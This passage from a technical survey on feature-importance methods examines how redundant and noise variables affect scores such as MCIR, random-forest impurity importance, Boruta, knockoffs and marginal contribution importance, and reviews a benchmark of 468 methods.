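- It depends on the model's predictions for combinations of values that are rare or absent in the data, as permutation importance does. In one of their simulations, a second feature was roughly three times the square of the first, which left large regions empty, and the decorrelated score came out much too small.
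- Errors in the fitted model feed into the score directly, whereas for ordinary leave-one-out importance only their squares matter. A correction exists in principle, but it requires estimating probability densities and works worst when features are strongly correlated, which is when people would want it.

When a feature has a perfect substitute, some authors would rather conclude that its importance can't be estimated than report a score near zero. They call this a matter of opinion, but it is at least safer for someone who might otherwise discard both the feature and its substitute.

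They also suggest leaving out groups of features. One starts with the feature of interest, adds the other features one at a time from most to least correlated with it, and plots the loss from dropping the whole group at each step. In the running example, the loss in R² is 0 for X1 alone, ½ for X1 and X3, and 1 for all three columns. The increase when X3 is added reveals that it is a clone of X1.

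### MCIR and the choice of neighbours

A newer score, the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), applies the leave-one-out idea to a small set of related features. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, explain the output of a fixed model, not the target itself. For each feature they choose a few "neighbours", other features that depend strongly on it. Let U be the mutual information that the feature adds about the output once its neighbours are known, and J the information that the feature and its neighbours provide together. The score is

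MCIR = 2U / (U + J)

This score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any feature that its neighbours determine. A score of 1 means the neighbours alone provide no information about the output. Each feature has its own denominator, so these scores have no fixed total either.

Suppose a model's output is X1 + 2·X2, where X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and each is the other's neighbour. Each flip adds 1 bit (U = 1) to the other's 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits (J = 2), so both score ⅔. If a clone X3 of X1 is added, and X1 and X3 are each other's neighbours, neither adds information to the other and both score zero. X2 still scores ⅔, so the total score falls from 4/3 to ⅔, as under leave-one-out importance.

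If X3's neighbour is X1 but X1's neighbour is still X2, the scores are ⅔ for X1, ⅔ for X2 and 0 for X3, and every version of stability holds. This violates symmetry, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that singling out one of two clones requires an asymmetric rule or outside knowledge. Their screening looks for strong correlation, which is symmetric, so it would normally make two clones each other's neighbours.

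One experiment used simulated household electricity data with four original features. It added between 5 and 40 copies of the most important feature, each with a little noise, and measured how many of the six pairs of original features changed order. MCIR reversed 1.4 to 1.6 pairs on average. Plain mutual information reversed none with 5 copies but about four with 10 or more. Extra columns can't change the mutual information between an existing feature and a fixed output, so those reversals must come from estimation error or from a change in the model's output. The sizes of the scores drifted about equally under both methods.

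A separate comparison on similar data suggests that MCIR behaves much like ordinary leave-one-out importance. Correlated proxies for the original features received 1.3% of the total importance under MCIR and 0.9% under leave-one-out, but 66% under Shapley effects. MCIR took 0.07 seconds to run, compared with 1.8 seconds for leave-one-out.

### Single-variable scores

Correlation and mutual information with the target are classic ways to rank features before fitting a model. Each score depends only on one feature and the target, so adding another variable can't change it, whether that variable is a clone, a function of several features or noise.

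Every copy raises the total of the single-variable scores. In the running example, each column has an R² of ½ on its own, so one clone raises the total from 1 to 1½, and ten clones raise it to 6. Adding a variable leaves the total unchanged only if the variable has no relation to the target. A feature that merely correlates with a useful one also gets credit. For example, if its correlation with a feature that determines the target is 0.6, it scores 0.36.

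Single-variable scores are stable because they ignore combinations of variables. Both coin flips in the XOR dataset score zero, and so does the column of sensor errors, even though adding it to the sensor reading would double the R². Leave-one-out importance gives all three variables a positive score, since dropping any one of them makes the prediction worse.

Even used together, the two scores can miss an important variable. If someone clones the first flip in the XOR dataset, its single-variable score is zero because it predicts nothing alone, and its leave-one-out score is zero because the clone replaces it. Yet deleting both copies would make the target unpredictable. To detect the flip, a score has to measure what it adds to the sets in between, such as the one that contains the second flip but not the clone.

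## How noise variables change scores in random forests and small samples

In theory, an uninformative variable leaves almost all of the scores discussed so far unchanged, but in practice adding a column of random numbers often changes them. In a random forest, the added column can shift importance from one useful feature to another, even with unlimited data. With limited data, the random numbers also match the target a little by chance, and many methods count that match as importance.

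Both effects occur in impurity importance, a score that many random forest programs report by default.

### Impurity importance

A decision tree repeatedly splits the rows of a dataset into smaller groups. At each node it splits the rows by the value of one feature, such as age over or under 60, so that the target varies less within the new groups. Impurity measures that variation. For a numerical target it is usually the variance, and for classes it is often the entropy (the uncertainty in bits) or the Gini index, which for two classes is proportional to the variance of a 0-or-1 target.

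The impurity decrease at a node is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its child nodes, weighted by the number of rows in each. A feature's importance in one tree is the sum of the decreases at every node that splits on that feature, each multiplied by the share of all rows that reach the node. The program then averages these sums over the trees. This takes almost no extra time, because the program already computes the decreases while growing the trees.

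Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, worked out what this score measures in an idealised forest. Each node picks a feature at random from those not yet used above it and makes one branch for each of the feature's values, and a branch ends only when it has used every feature. With p features, entropy as the impurity, and unlimited trees and data, the importance of feature i is

Σₖ 1 / [C(p, k) · (p − k)] · Σ_B I(i; target | B)

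where k runs from 0 to p − 1, C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the p features, and B runs over all sets of k other features. The last term is the mutual information that i adds about the target once B is known.

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) point out in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* that the weight in this formula equals k!(p − k − 1)!/p!, the weight in the Shapley value. The importance is therefore the Shapley value with mutual information as the value function. This makes sense because a path down a totally randomised tree adds features one at a time in random order. With variance as the impurity, the value function is R² times the variance of the target.

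Louppe had already proved the main consequences directly. The scores sum to the mutual information between all the features and the target. A variable scores zero exactly when it is uninformative, and adding such a variable changes no other score. If a node splits on noise, the useful split happens one level lower, in each child node. Each child has a smaller share of the rows, but the shares add up to the parent's, so the useful feature's score stays the same. Adding clones has the effects derived earlier for Shapley values.

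Louppe's main example is a seven-segment display that shows the digits 0 to 9. The features are the segments' on-off states and the target is the digit, so the scores sum to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The lower-left segment has the highest score, 0.66. When Louppe added five or more copies of it, its own score became the lowest.

### Picking the best of K features

At each node, ordinary random forests draw K features at random and split on the one with the largest impurity decrease. This usually improves predictions, but the Shapley formula no longer applies when K is greater than 1. Strong features are chosen near the top of the tree, and weaker ones are used only after the strong ones have reduced the impurity. On the display, raising K from 1 to 7 increases the score of the upper-left segment from 0.58 to 0.80 and lowers that of the lower-right one from 0.23 to 0.12. The total stays at 3.32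 bits, because with unlimited data any fully grown tree extracts all the information in the features.

A noise column can change how this total is divided. In another of Louppe's examples, X1 determines the target and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of X1. For example, if X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 matches it in 99% of rows, X1 alone provides 1 bit of information about the target and X2 alone provides 0.92. If K = 2, both features are candidates at every node. Every tree splits on X1 first, which leaves nothing to predict, so X2 scores 0.

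With one column of pure noise added and K still at 2, the first node draws one of three equally likely pairs: X1 and X2, X1 and the noise, or X2 and the noise. X2 makes the first split when X1 is not drawn, which happens in a third of the trees. In those trees, X2 scores 0.92 bits at the first split and X1 scores the remaining 0.08 bits further down.

| Forest | X1 | X2 | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
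| K = 1, with or without noise | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| K = 2, no noise column | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| K = 2, one noise column | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| K = 2, very many noise columns | near 0.54 | near 0.46 | 0 | 1 |

The total importance is stable, and so is the total for the original variables, because the noise itself scores 0. But the individual scores change, with X2 going from no credit to almost a third of the total. With more noise columns, X1 and X2 rarely appear in the same draw, so the scores approach those for K = 1.

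A feature's score depends on where in the tree the feature appears, so the score can be higher for a target about which the feature carries less information. Sutera and colleagues construct an example with two targets and two features, X1 and X2. X1 carries more information about the first target than about the second, both alone (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and once X2 is known (0.269 against 0.243). With K = 2, X1 nevertheless scores 0.091 for the first target and 0.243 for the second, because the tree splits on X1 at the top for the first target and below X2 for the second.

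Standard forests also split each node into two branches, however many values the feature has. Louppe shows that this changes importance scores, using an example with three equally likely rows. X1 is 0, 1 and 2 in these rows, while X2 and the target are both 0, 1 and 1. Each feature determines the target, and with one branch per value each scores 0.46 bits. With two-way splits at random cut points, X1 gets 0.38 and X2 gets 0.54, because cutting X1 between 1 and 2 leaves rows with different targets in the same branch, where X2 can still be chosen to separate them.

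### Chance matches in small samples

Everything up to here assumed that the true probabilities are known. In a finite table, even a random column has some correlation with the target. If someone fits a linear regression to p noise columns and n rows, the expected R² is

p / (n − 1)

Once the mean is subtracted, the n target values can vary in n − 1 independent directions. Each noise column adds one random direction that the regression can fit, and that direction contains on average 1/(n − 1) of the target's variance. With 20 noise columns and 101 rows, the expected R² is 0.20, even though the columns are unrelated to the target.

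Shapley values computed from this R² contain the same error. If the dataset contains only the 20 noise columns, their scores sum to 0.20 on average when they should sum to 0. If it also contains a feature X that determines the target, the total can't exceed 1, so the noise columns' scores reduce X's score. On average, 10 noise columns come before X in a random order and have already explained 0.10 of the variance, so X's score drops from 1 to 0.90.

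The effect is much stronger for value functions that treat each combination of values as a separate case. In an example from Pries and colleagues, five columns of random digits each get a score of 1/5. Five digits have 100,000 possible combinations, so in a table of 1,000 rows, about 99% of the rows have a unique combination. As with the unique measurements under observational SHAP, the digits identify the row, so the five columns appear to determine the target and share the full score of 1. The error is in the value function's output, which the Shapley formula divides correctly.

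### Why trees give credit to noise

A tree looks for the best split in the same rows that it uses to measure the improvement, and deep in the tree there are few rows left. Louppe quotes an approximation for the mutual information that an independent variable appears to have with the target at a node with N rows:

(number of values − 1) · (number of classes − 1) / (2N · ln 2)

With a yes-or-no target and 120 rows, an uninformative variable appears to provide, on average, 0.006 bits of information if it has two values and 0.11 bits if it has 20. At a node with only 12 rows, the two-valued variable appears to provide 0.06 bits.

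Louppe trained three kinds of random forest on 120 rows with a random binary target and five noise variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 values. The true importance of each variable is zero. In all three kinds of forest, the scores summed to about 1 bit, the full entropy of the target, because the fully grown trees fit the training rows exactly. The continuous and 20-valued variables scored nearly three times as much as the two-valued one.

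Strobl and colleagues argued in 2007 that this preference arises because a variable with many possible cut points has more chances to produce a good split by luck. Louppe argues that these extra chances make the problem worse but don't cause it, since the same pattern appears when trees choose both the feature and the cut point at random. He attributes the problem to unreliable impurity estimates at small nodes.

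Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a limit on the damage. They assume that the noise features are independent of each other and of the useful ones. If a tree has depth at most d and at least m rows in each leaf, the noise features together earn an expected importance of at most a constant times

d · log(np) / m

Here p counts all features. Adding noise columns raises this bound only logarithmically, while doubling the minimum leaf size halves it. Random forests usually grow deep trees with tiny leaves, which is the worst case for this bound.

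Importance scores can stay skewed even with more data. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, study a target equal to X + Z + ε, where X is continuous, Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, ε is random error, and all three are independent with variance 1. X and Z contribute equally to the target, but as the number of rows grows, a fully grown tree's importance shares approach 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Z. Once the tree has split on Z, it can't use Z again on that branch. It keeps splitting on X until every leaf is pure, so X also gets credit for the random error.

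### Scores scaled to sum to 1

The same theorem applies to adding a continuous noise column. Let the target be Z + ε, with Z as the only feature. A tree can split on Z once, so Z correctly scores 1, and the rest of the variance remains unexplained. If the noise column is added, a fully grown tree uses it to fit the random error. In the limit of infinite data, Z still scores 1, but so does the noise.

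| Target = Z + ε | Z | Noise column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, before | 1 | – | 1 |
| Unscaled, after | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scaled to sum to 1, before | 1 | – | 1 |
| Scaled to sum to 1, after | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Many programs, including scikit-learn, divide the impurity scores by their sum before reporting them. The total is then 1 both before and after adding the variable, so a user who checks only the total won't notice that Z has lost half of its score. The problem is visible in the unscaled scores because their total doubles.

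Even unscaled scores can hide this effect when the dataset already has a continuous feature. In the example with X, Z and ε, fully grown trees already assign the entire variance of 3. Adding a continuous noise column can only shift importance from X to that column, so the total stays at 3.

Importance scores scaled to total 1 also cannot show that every feature is uninformative, because even a tiny total improvement due to chance is divided by itself and becomes 1. In the test by Pries and colleagues, several random forest scores had the correct total on every dataset except those in which all features were uninformative, where the total should have been 0.

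### Measuring on other rows and correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is to stop growing the trees early. In one of Louppe's simulations, a binary variable changed the probability of a "yes" from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other four variables were noise. The useful variable scored nearly six times as much as any other in trees with a single split, but the noise variables scored higher than it did in deep trees.

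Another remedy is to fit the model on some rows and measure importance on others. For linear regression, this removes the false credit but introduces a penalty. With 20 normally distributed noise columns and 101 training rows, the expected squared error on new rows is about 25% higher than from predicting the average, so total importance falls from 0 to about −0.25. A value function measured this way can decrease when a feature is added, and the stability results for Shapley values no longer apply exactly.

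Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the rows. Li, Wang and colleagues use these "out-of-bag" rows to correct impurity importance. They show that a feature's impurity importance equals the average, over the training rows, of the target times the feature's contribution to the tree's prediction. A noise feature's contributions follow the random errors in the training rows, so this average is positive. The corrected score uses the out-of-bag rows instead, where the contributions are unrelated to the target and the average is close to zero. In simulations and on a genomic dataset, the corrected score often separated useful from useless features better than existing scores, by 5% to 10% in AUC.

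*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows that noise variables still receive importance if the impurities are simply recomputed from out-of-bag rows. When the variance within a group of N rows is computed by dividing by N, it is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true variance. Splitting the group makes both parts smaller and the underestimate worse, so a useless split appears to reduce the variance by 1/N of its true value, or a tenth at a node with 10 rows. Dividing by N − 1 instead, the usual correction for a sample variance, brings the expected score of a useless split to exactly zero.

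Li and Melikechi change the data rather than the algorithm. They add a random number to every value of a categorical feature, small enough to keep the categories distinct, so that a binary column has as many possible cut points as a continuous one. In the example with X and Z, both shares then approach ½.

They tested this "jittering" on simulated data with 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 binary ones. Five features of each kind were useful. With independent features and linear effects, a random forest ranked a useful feature above a useless one 80% of the time. Jittering raised this to 94%. An out-of-bag correction and conditional inference forests, which choose splits by statistical tests, each reached 92%. When each continuous feature was correlated with a binary one, jittering raised the random forest's figure from 71% to 86%. Jittering made little difference to the rankings from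 XGBoost.

They also looked at 306 patients with bladder cancer, where stage is a known predictor of survival. An ordinary random forest gave stage a median rank of 36 among 425 features, almost all of them continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. With jittering, the median rank was 1.

Jittering lets features compete fairly for splits, but they still get credit for fitting random error. If X and Z each explain a variance of 1, their unscaled scores would each approach 1.5 rather than 1. A new noise column would still earn a score, and in a fully grown forest the other features' scores would fall by the same total amount.

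### Noise columns as a yardstick

If noise variables always receive some importance, one can add them on purpose to measure how much. In an early version of this method, Sandri and Zuccolotto added artificial uninformative variables to estimate the bias in impurity importance. Nembrini and colleagues later made the correction fast enough for everyday use. The correction subtracts the score of a meaningless version of each feature from the feature's own score. A shuffled copy is convenient because it has the same values as the original, and therefore the same number of cut points.

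Boruta, a widely used selection method, adds a shuffled "shadow" copy of every feature, fits a random forest to the enlarged dataset and keeps only the features that score higher than the shadows. The shadows' scores adjust to the number of rows and columns in the dataset, unlike a fixed threshold such as 0.01.

Adding shadows, like adding any noise column, can also change the scores of the real features. In the example with X1 and its slightly noisy copy X2, a forest with K = 2 gives X2 a score of 0. Adding one shadow for each feature raises X2's score to 0.36, well above the scores of both shadows. This helps someone who wants to find every feature related to the target, but the new score describes a different forest from the one without shadows.

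Shuffling breaks a feature's relation to the other features as well as to the target. A useless feature that is correlated with a useful one can therefore score higher than its shadow, which lacks that correlation. Knockoffs are artificial copies that avoid this problem. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs carry no information about the target beyond what the real features provide. A feature has to score higher than its own knockoff to be selected, and the method keeps the expected share of false selections below a level the user chooses.

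Boruta and knockoffs treat identical columns differently. If X and C are identical, both usually beat their shadows, and Boruta keeps both. With knockoffs, swapping X and its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the columns unchanged. Since X matches C on every row, its knockoff must too, which makes the knockoff identical to X, so X can't beat it. The same holds for C, so neither column passes. Leave-one-out importance also gives both columns a score of zero.

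Li and Melikechi used shuffled copies to test selection methods on seven real datasets, in areas such as medicine, finance and chemistry. They added a shuffled copy of every column to each dataset, then ran a procedure meant to keep false selections at 10%. With ordinary random forest scores, the procedure selected an average of 14.7 of the 41 copies in a chemical dataset and 9.8 of the 25 in a thyroid dataset. It selected none in a heart disease dataset and between 4 and 11 in the other four. With jittered features, the average was at most 0.2 in every dataset. Even without jittering, XGBoost's scores did much better than the ordinary forest's, with an average of at most 2.7 copies selected.

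Boruta directly tests whether noise could be mistaken for a useful feature, but it did worse than impurity importance in a broader benchmark. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 26 datasets, with rules fixed in advance. Each method ranked the features, and several types of model then made predictions from the top 5, 10, 15 or 20. Boruta came 12th by average rank in AUC, with a mean AUC of 0.845, while ranking features by impurity importance gave 0.862. On 24 further datasets, Boruta came sixth of 13, again behind impurity importance.

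Boruta did better at choosing the same features when the training rows changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it scored 0.83 on the first group of datasets and 0.66 on the second. Impurity importance was slightly more consistent on both, at 0.85 and 0.74. So the shadows improved neither the predictions nor the consistency of the ranking. But Oh used every method to fill a list of fixed length, so these results don't test the use of shadows to decide where the list should end.

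## What a test of 468 methods found

Pries and colleagues tested for a stable total in what they call the largest known collection of importance methods. Of 468 methods, 369 failed, 92 passed and 7 gave no result. The failure rate of about 80% is less damning than it sounds, because the failures include methods that can't have a stable total, methods that were never meant to have one and methods whose scores vary from run to run.

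### How the test worked

The collection included any importance method for classification with available R or Python code, plus some that were easy to program, for a total of 196 base methods. Many of these need a prediction model or a selection rule, and trying different ones brought the number to 468, including the Berkelmans-Pries score. Permutation importance, for example, appears nearly 20 times, once for each model, so the total reflects software configurations more than distinct ideas about importance.

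Each method ran once per dataset with its default settings and a limit of one hour. The datasets were small and artificial, with discrete values and mostly 1,000 rows. Pries and colleagues included every possible combination of values equally often instead of drawing rows at random. This makes a noise column exactly independent of the target, so it can appear related to the target by chance only if the method itself resamples or splits the rows. The datasets with three binary noise columns and a binary noise target have 2,000 rows because 1,000 isn't divisible by their 16 combinations.

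The targets also contain no random error. In every dataset, the features together either determine the target or provide no information about it, so the correct Berkelmans-Pries scores always add up to 1 or 0.

The test for a stable total compares 11 pairs of datasets, and a change of more than 0.01 in any pair is a failure. *Fundamentals of Data Science*, Pries's dissertation, gives the number of methods with an unstable total in each pair:

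| Features at the start | Change | Unstable totals |
|---|---|---|
| Three coin flips that form a binary number, the target | Clone of one flip | 188 |
| The same | Clone and one column that determines the target | 302 |
| The same | Clone and two such columns | 311 |
| The same | Clone and two such columns, in a different order | 299 |
| Three noise columns | Constant column | 163 |
| The target rounded to 10, 50 and 1,000 levels | Versions with 20 and 100 levels | 190 |
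| The same | Clone of the 1,000-level version | 95 |
| One column that determines the target, two noise columns | A second such column replaces one noise column | 203 |
| The same | Two such columns replace both noise columns | 194 |
| Two coin flips with XOR as the target | Clone of one flip | 124 |
| The same | Noise column | 117 |

Two of these comparisons replace columns instead of adding them. The total should still stay the same, because one column already determines the target.

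### Which additions caused the failures

Adding columns that determine the target caused the most instability, with around 300 methods unstable in each of the three comparisons that added them to the binary number. Those comparisons also added a clone, but adding the clone alone made only 188 methods unstable.

Squared correlation shows why a clone's effect is easier to miss. The target is X1 + 2·X2 + 4·X3, so X1 accounts for only 1/21 of the target's variance, and cloning X1 raises the total by about 0.05. The first column that determines the target contains the target's square. Its squared correlation with the target is 0.92, so adding it raises the total almost 20 times as much. A method with smaller scores could stay within the tolerance when the clone is added but fail when the squared target is added.

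Adding a constant changed the total importance for 163 methods. This is harder to excuse, because a constant is uninformative and the total should stay the same under every version of stability. One method based on support vector machines came closer than any other existing method to the correct total on every dataset, but it gave each column an importance of 0.5 when all of them were useless. Adding a constant to three noise columns would therefore raise its total from 1.5 to 2.

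Some failures come from undefined scores. The F score from analysis of variance divides a feature's variation between target classes by its variation within them, so a constant feature scores 0/0. Pries and colleagues count a change from a defined to an undefined total as a failure. Five methods, including two versions of the F score, failed only for this reason.

The same F score seems to have passed the clone test by accident. In the binary-number dataset, each flip has only one value within each target class, so the variation within classes is zero and the score is infinite. Adding a clone leaves the total infinite, and the test treats two infinite totals as equal. Three of the 92 methods passed only because the test also treats two undefined totals as equal.

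### Methods that must fail and methods that must pass

Of the 369 methods that failed, 279 raised the total at least once and 232 lowered it at least once, so at least 142 did both. If the five methods with undefined totals are counted as doing neither, the minimum rises to 147.

When a method scores each variable separately, cloning a feature that is informative on its own always raises the total score. With mutual information, the three flips in the binary number score 1 bit each, for a total of 3 bits. Adding a clone raises the total to 4 bits, adding a column that determines the target raises it to 7, and adding a second such column raises it to 10. In the XOR dataset, cloning a feature leaves the total at zero because no feature is informative on its own.

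Total leave-one-out importance has to fall when a redundant column is added. If importance is measured by accuracy and the model is as good as possible, the best guess without one of the three flips is right half of the time, so each flip scores ½ and the total is 1.5. Adding a clone of one flip lowers the total to 1, and adding a column that determines the target lowers it to 0.

Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values can go either way, depending on how the refitted model uses the new column.

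Shapley values computed from the data pass because of efficiency, if the program calculates them exactly. Scores divided by their sum also pass, however the individual features' scores change. A method can also pass by missing the information altogether. AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the two XOR flips a total of 0 instead of 1 because its trees split only once by default and neither flip helps alone. Adding the clone or the noise column left its total at 0, so AdaBoost passed.

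A method that gave every feature a score of zero would also pass this test and nine of the other 17 that Pries and colleagues ran, including those for equal treatment of interchangeable features and for scores between 0 and 1. One score in the collection, based on a baseline "null" model that ignores the features, passed ten tests and ranked in the top 20.

### How much the count shows

The tolerance of 0.01 is absolute, although the methods use very different scales. A change of half a percent passes if a method's scores sum to 1, but is 50 times the tolerance if they sum to 100. A total that doubles from 0.004 to 0.008 also passes.

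Even two implementations of one method can differ in scale. *xplainfi* (2026) compares five importance methods across up to four software packages each, combining 25 repetitions and rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. The permutation scores were almost identical in all packages but one. That package gave the same ranking but different scores, probably because it measured error differently. Rescaling scores by dividing them by their sum would not suit a test of the total, because every total would become 1. Dividing both totals by the original total would avoid that problem and put the changes on a common scale.

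Random variation is a separate problem. Pries and colleagues ran one random forest method twice on the dataset with a clone and one column that determines the target:

| Run | Clone | X1 | X2 | X3 | Column that determines the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.1 | 11.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 94.6 |
| Second | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 37.1 | 93.5 |

The total changed by 1.1, or 110 times the tolerance, although nothing had been added. The method would also have failed with a relative tolerance of 1%, because the change is about 1.2%. Repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of the new column from the variation between runs.

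Another of the 18 tests suggests that such variation is common. It compares datasets that differ only in column order, and 288 methods changed at least one feature's score by more than 0.01. Some of these methods may depend on column order, like the R function that keeps the first of two identical columns, but a method that uses random numbers can fail the test even if column order doesn't affect it. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging at least 25 separately trained models so that rankings flip less than 1% of the time.

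Pries and colleagues stress that a pass means only that their datasets produced no counterexample. These datasets are also easier than real ones because their informative targets contain no random error. A fully grown tree therefore has no such error to fit with a noise column, so the test can't detect the doubling of unscaled impurity scores described in the previous section.

Some methods also went through fewer comparisons. On each of the three datasets with a rounded target, at least 63 methods exceeded the time limit. Only seven methods have no result for the stable total, so at least 56 of the slow ones were judged on an incomplete set of comparisons. Timeouts don't explain why cloning the finest version of the target destabilized only half as many methods as adding two coarser versions, since both comparisons start from the same dataset.

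Pries and colleagues tested for properties they had proved for their own method, so it passed all 18 tests. The runners-up passed 11. The axioms of Catav and colleagues would have led to different tests, because they allow the total to grow but don't allow adding a feature to lower another's score. Pries and colleagues acknowledge that the tests differ in difficulty and that users may care about some properties more than others. They say they wanted to find out which methods have the properties, not to produce the fairest ranking.

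### Stable totals and individual scores

Two of the tests measure how adding a column changes each earlier feature's score. Because the Berkelmans-Pries score can rise or fall after an addition, Pries and colleagues count a method as passing if it shows such a change. At least one earlier feature gained more than 0.01 under 243 methods, and at least one lost more than 0.01 under 314. The gains are harder to interpret because one of the added columns brings new information, the second flip of an XOR pair.

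An earlier feature can lose importance even when the total does not fall. Only 232 methods ever lowered the total, so at least 82 reduced the importance of an earlier feature without ever lowering the total. The Berkelmans-Pries score is one of them, as its results on the binary-number dataset showed.

Another test checks whether cloning a variable raises the original's score. The score rose under 58 methods, 365 methods passed, and 45 gave no result. A method passes whether it leaves the original's score unchanged or halves it, so the test can't distinguish methods that keep each variable's score stable from methods that split credit between the original and its clone.

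Among the 20 methods that passed the most tests, half failed the test for a stable total. At least ten of the 20 never changed an earlier feature's score by more than the tolerance. The 20 include several single-variable scores, such as Spearman correlation and Cramér's V (a measure of association between categories), which leave every earlier score unchanged, so the total can grow when a variable is added.

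### Later benchmarks

Benchmarks since 2023 have tested fewer methods and asked related but different questions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested measures against their minimal axiom, under which only features with unique information score above zero. When they simulated their example with a correlation of 0.6, using gradient boosting on 10,000 rows and 100 repetitions, the estimated Shapley values again assigned importance to the irrelevant feature. In broader experiments with simulated and real data, using models from random forests to neural networks, the measures that satisfy the axiom assigned zero to the same irrelevant features. Unlike the 468-method test, these experiments included repetitions, but their setting rules out exact copies.

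*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* does include a test of redundancy, as part of a benchmark called ERI-Bench. It pairs a feature with a second one that gradually becomes a copy, merges the two inputs, and measures how far the explanation moves. The main comparison covers brain recordings, movement sensors and Norwegian electricity demand, with ten random seeds and no retraining. The movement, called drift, is zero for a perfectly consistent method:

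| Method | Drift after merging redundant features | Drift after adding small noise to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.91, 0.76, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.76, 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

The drift is large, but it is nearly the same when the inputs only receive a little noise, so it is hard to attribute to redundancy. MCIR has a drift of exactly zero in every test, but that value is a result of how the benchmark treats MCIR and was not measured.

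The redundancy test also discards the second feature's score before comparing the explanations, instead of adding it to the first. A method that splits credit evenly between two copies of a feature therefore loses half of the credit in the comparison, even if the copies' scores add up to the original score.

A smaller experiment in the same benchmark duplicates one axis of a movement sensor. SHAP gave the original 0.33 and the duplicate 0.31, and integrated gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40. Near-equal scores are expected under symmetry, but random attributions were just as close, at 0.51 and 0.50. Testing whether duplication changes the total would also require the scores of all the features from before the duplication.

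## Measures designed to withstand redundant variables

Researchers have designed several scores for datasets that contain copies. Symmetry (equal scores for identical columns), a stable total and stable individual scores conflict when a copy is added, so every design drops one of them or relies on outside information. The total can grow under scores meant for scientific research and can shrink under most payment rules for data markets. Group scores keep the total fixed, but someone has to decide which columns belong together.

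### Marginal contribution importance

Catav and colleagues score a feature by the most it adds to any set of features:

score(i) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

They derive this formula from three axioms:

- **Marginal contribution.** A feature scores at least what it adds to all the other features together.
- **Elimination.** Removing features can't raise the scores of those that remain.
- **Minimalism.** The score is the smallest one that satisfies the first two axioms.

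Only the largest gain satisfies all three axioms. Let S be the set of features to which feature i adds most. In a reduced dataset containing only i and the features in S, the first axiom requires i to score at least what it adds to S. The elimination axiom requires i to score at least as much in the full dataset as in the reduced one, so its score there cannot be lower than the largest gain. Since the largest gain also satisfies the first two axioms, minimalism selects it.

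A similarly short proof shows that adding a clone leaves the existing features' scores unchanged. Suppose C, a clone of B, is added. No score falls, by the elimination axiom. To check that none rises, consider any existing feature and the set to which it now adds most. If the set doesn't contain C, it was available before. If it does, replacing C with B gives a set that was available before and leaves the feature's gain the same. In both cases, the feature's old score was at least as high as its new one.

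The swap works only because B can replace C, so the proof doesn't cover every redundant variable. In the earlier example, the target equals X1, X2 is an unrelated coin flip, and the added variable is Z = X1 XOR X2. The marginal contribution importance of X2 is 0 before Z is added and 1 afterwards, because X2 and Z together determine the target, while Z alone gives no information about it. The total importance across all variables rises from 1 to 3.

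Marginal contribution importance is the largest gain a feature produces when added to any set of other features, so it is never below the feature's Shapley value, single-variable score or leave-one-out score. Under diminishing returns, a feature adds the most when it is added to the empty set, so its marginal contribution importance equals its single-variable score v({i}). The two differ only when the feature adds more in combination with others than alone, and a scientist can then use the set that produces the largest gain to identify which combination to examine.

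The main practical problem is the amount of computation. An exact calculation for 50 features needs a model for each of about 10¹⁵ subsets. If a feature's largest gain always comes from a set of at most two others, about 21,000 models are enough. Catav and colleagues think this kind of assumption may suit genetics, where combinations of more than a few genes may rarely matter. Another option is to sample random orders of the features and keep the largest gain seen, but any error will then be an underestimate of the score.

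The method was tested on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients, who between them had four subtypes of the disease, using 32,768 random orderings of the genes. One test compared each method's ranking with the genes that biologists already associate with the disease. Another added three copies of each method's top gene and measured how much the ranking changed.

| Method | Match with known genes, top 3 and top 20 (1 is perfect) | Change after copying, top 3 and top 10 (0 is none) |
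|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1.00, 0.88 | 0.00, 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.77, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.13 |
| Single-variable | 1.00, 0.82 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.17 |

After the copying, the gene previously ranked third replaced the top gene in first place in the Shapley ranking. On six other datasets, including heart disease, wine quality and bank marketing, the top feature lost first place under Shapley values in only two, because its lead was large enough in the other four. Marginal contribution scores hardly changed on any of the six, although small shifts among the low-ranked wine features changed the full ranking more than it changed under Shapley values (0.18 against 0.05).

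These results support the stability proof, but they give little reason to prefer the method to one that needs much less computation. The single-variable score matched the known genes equally well in the top 3, 5 and 10, and it was at least as stable. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes have no strong joint effects, which the computationally heavy search is meant to find.

### Credit for unrelated features

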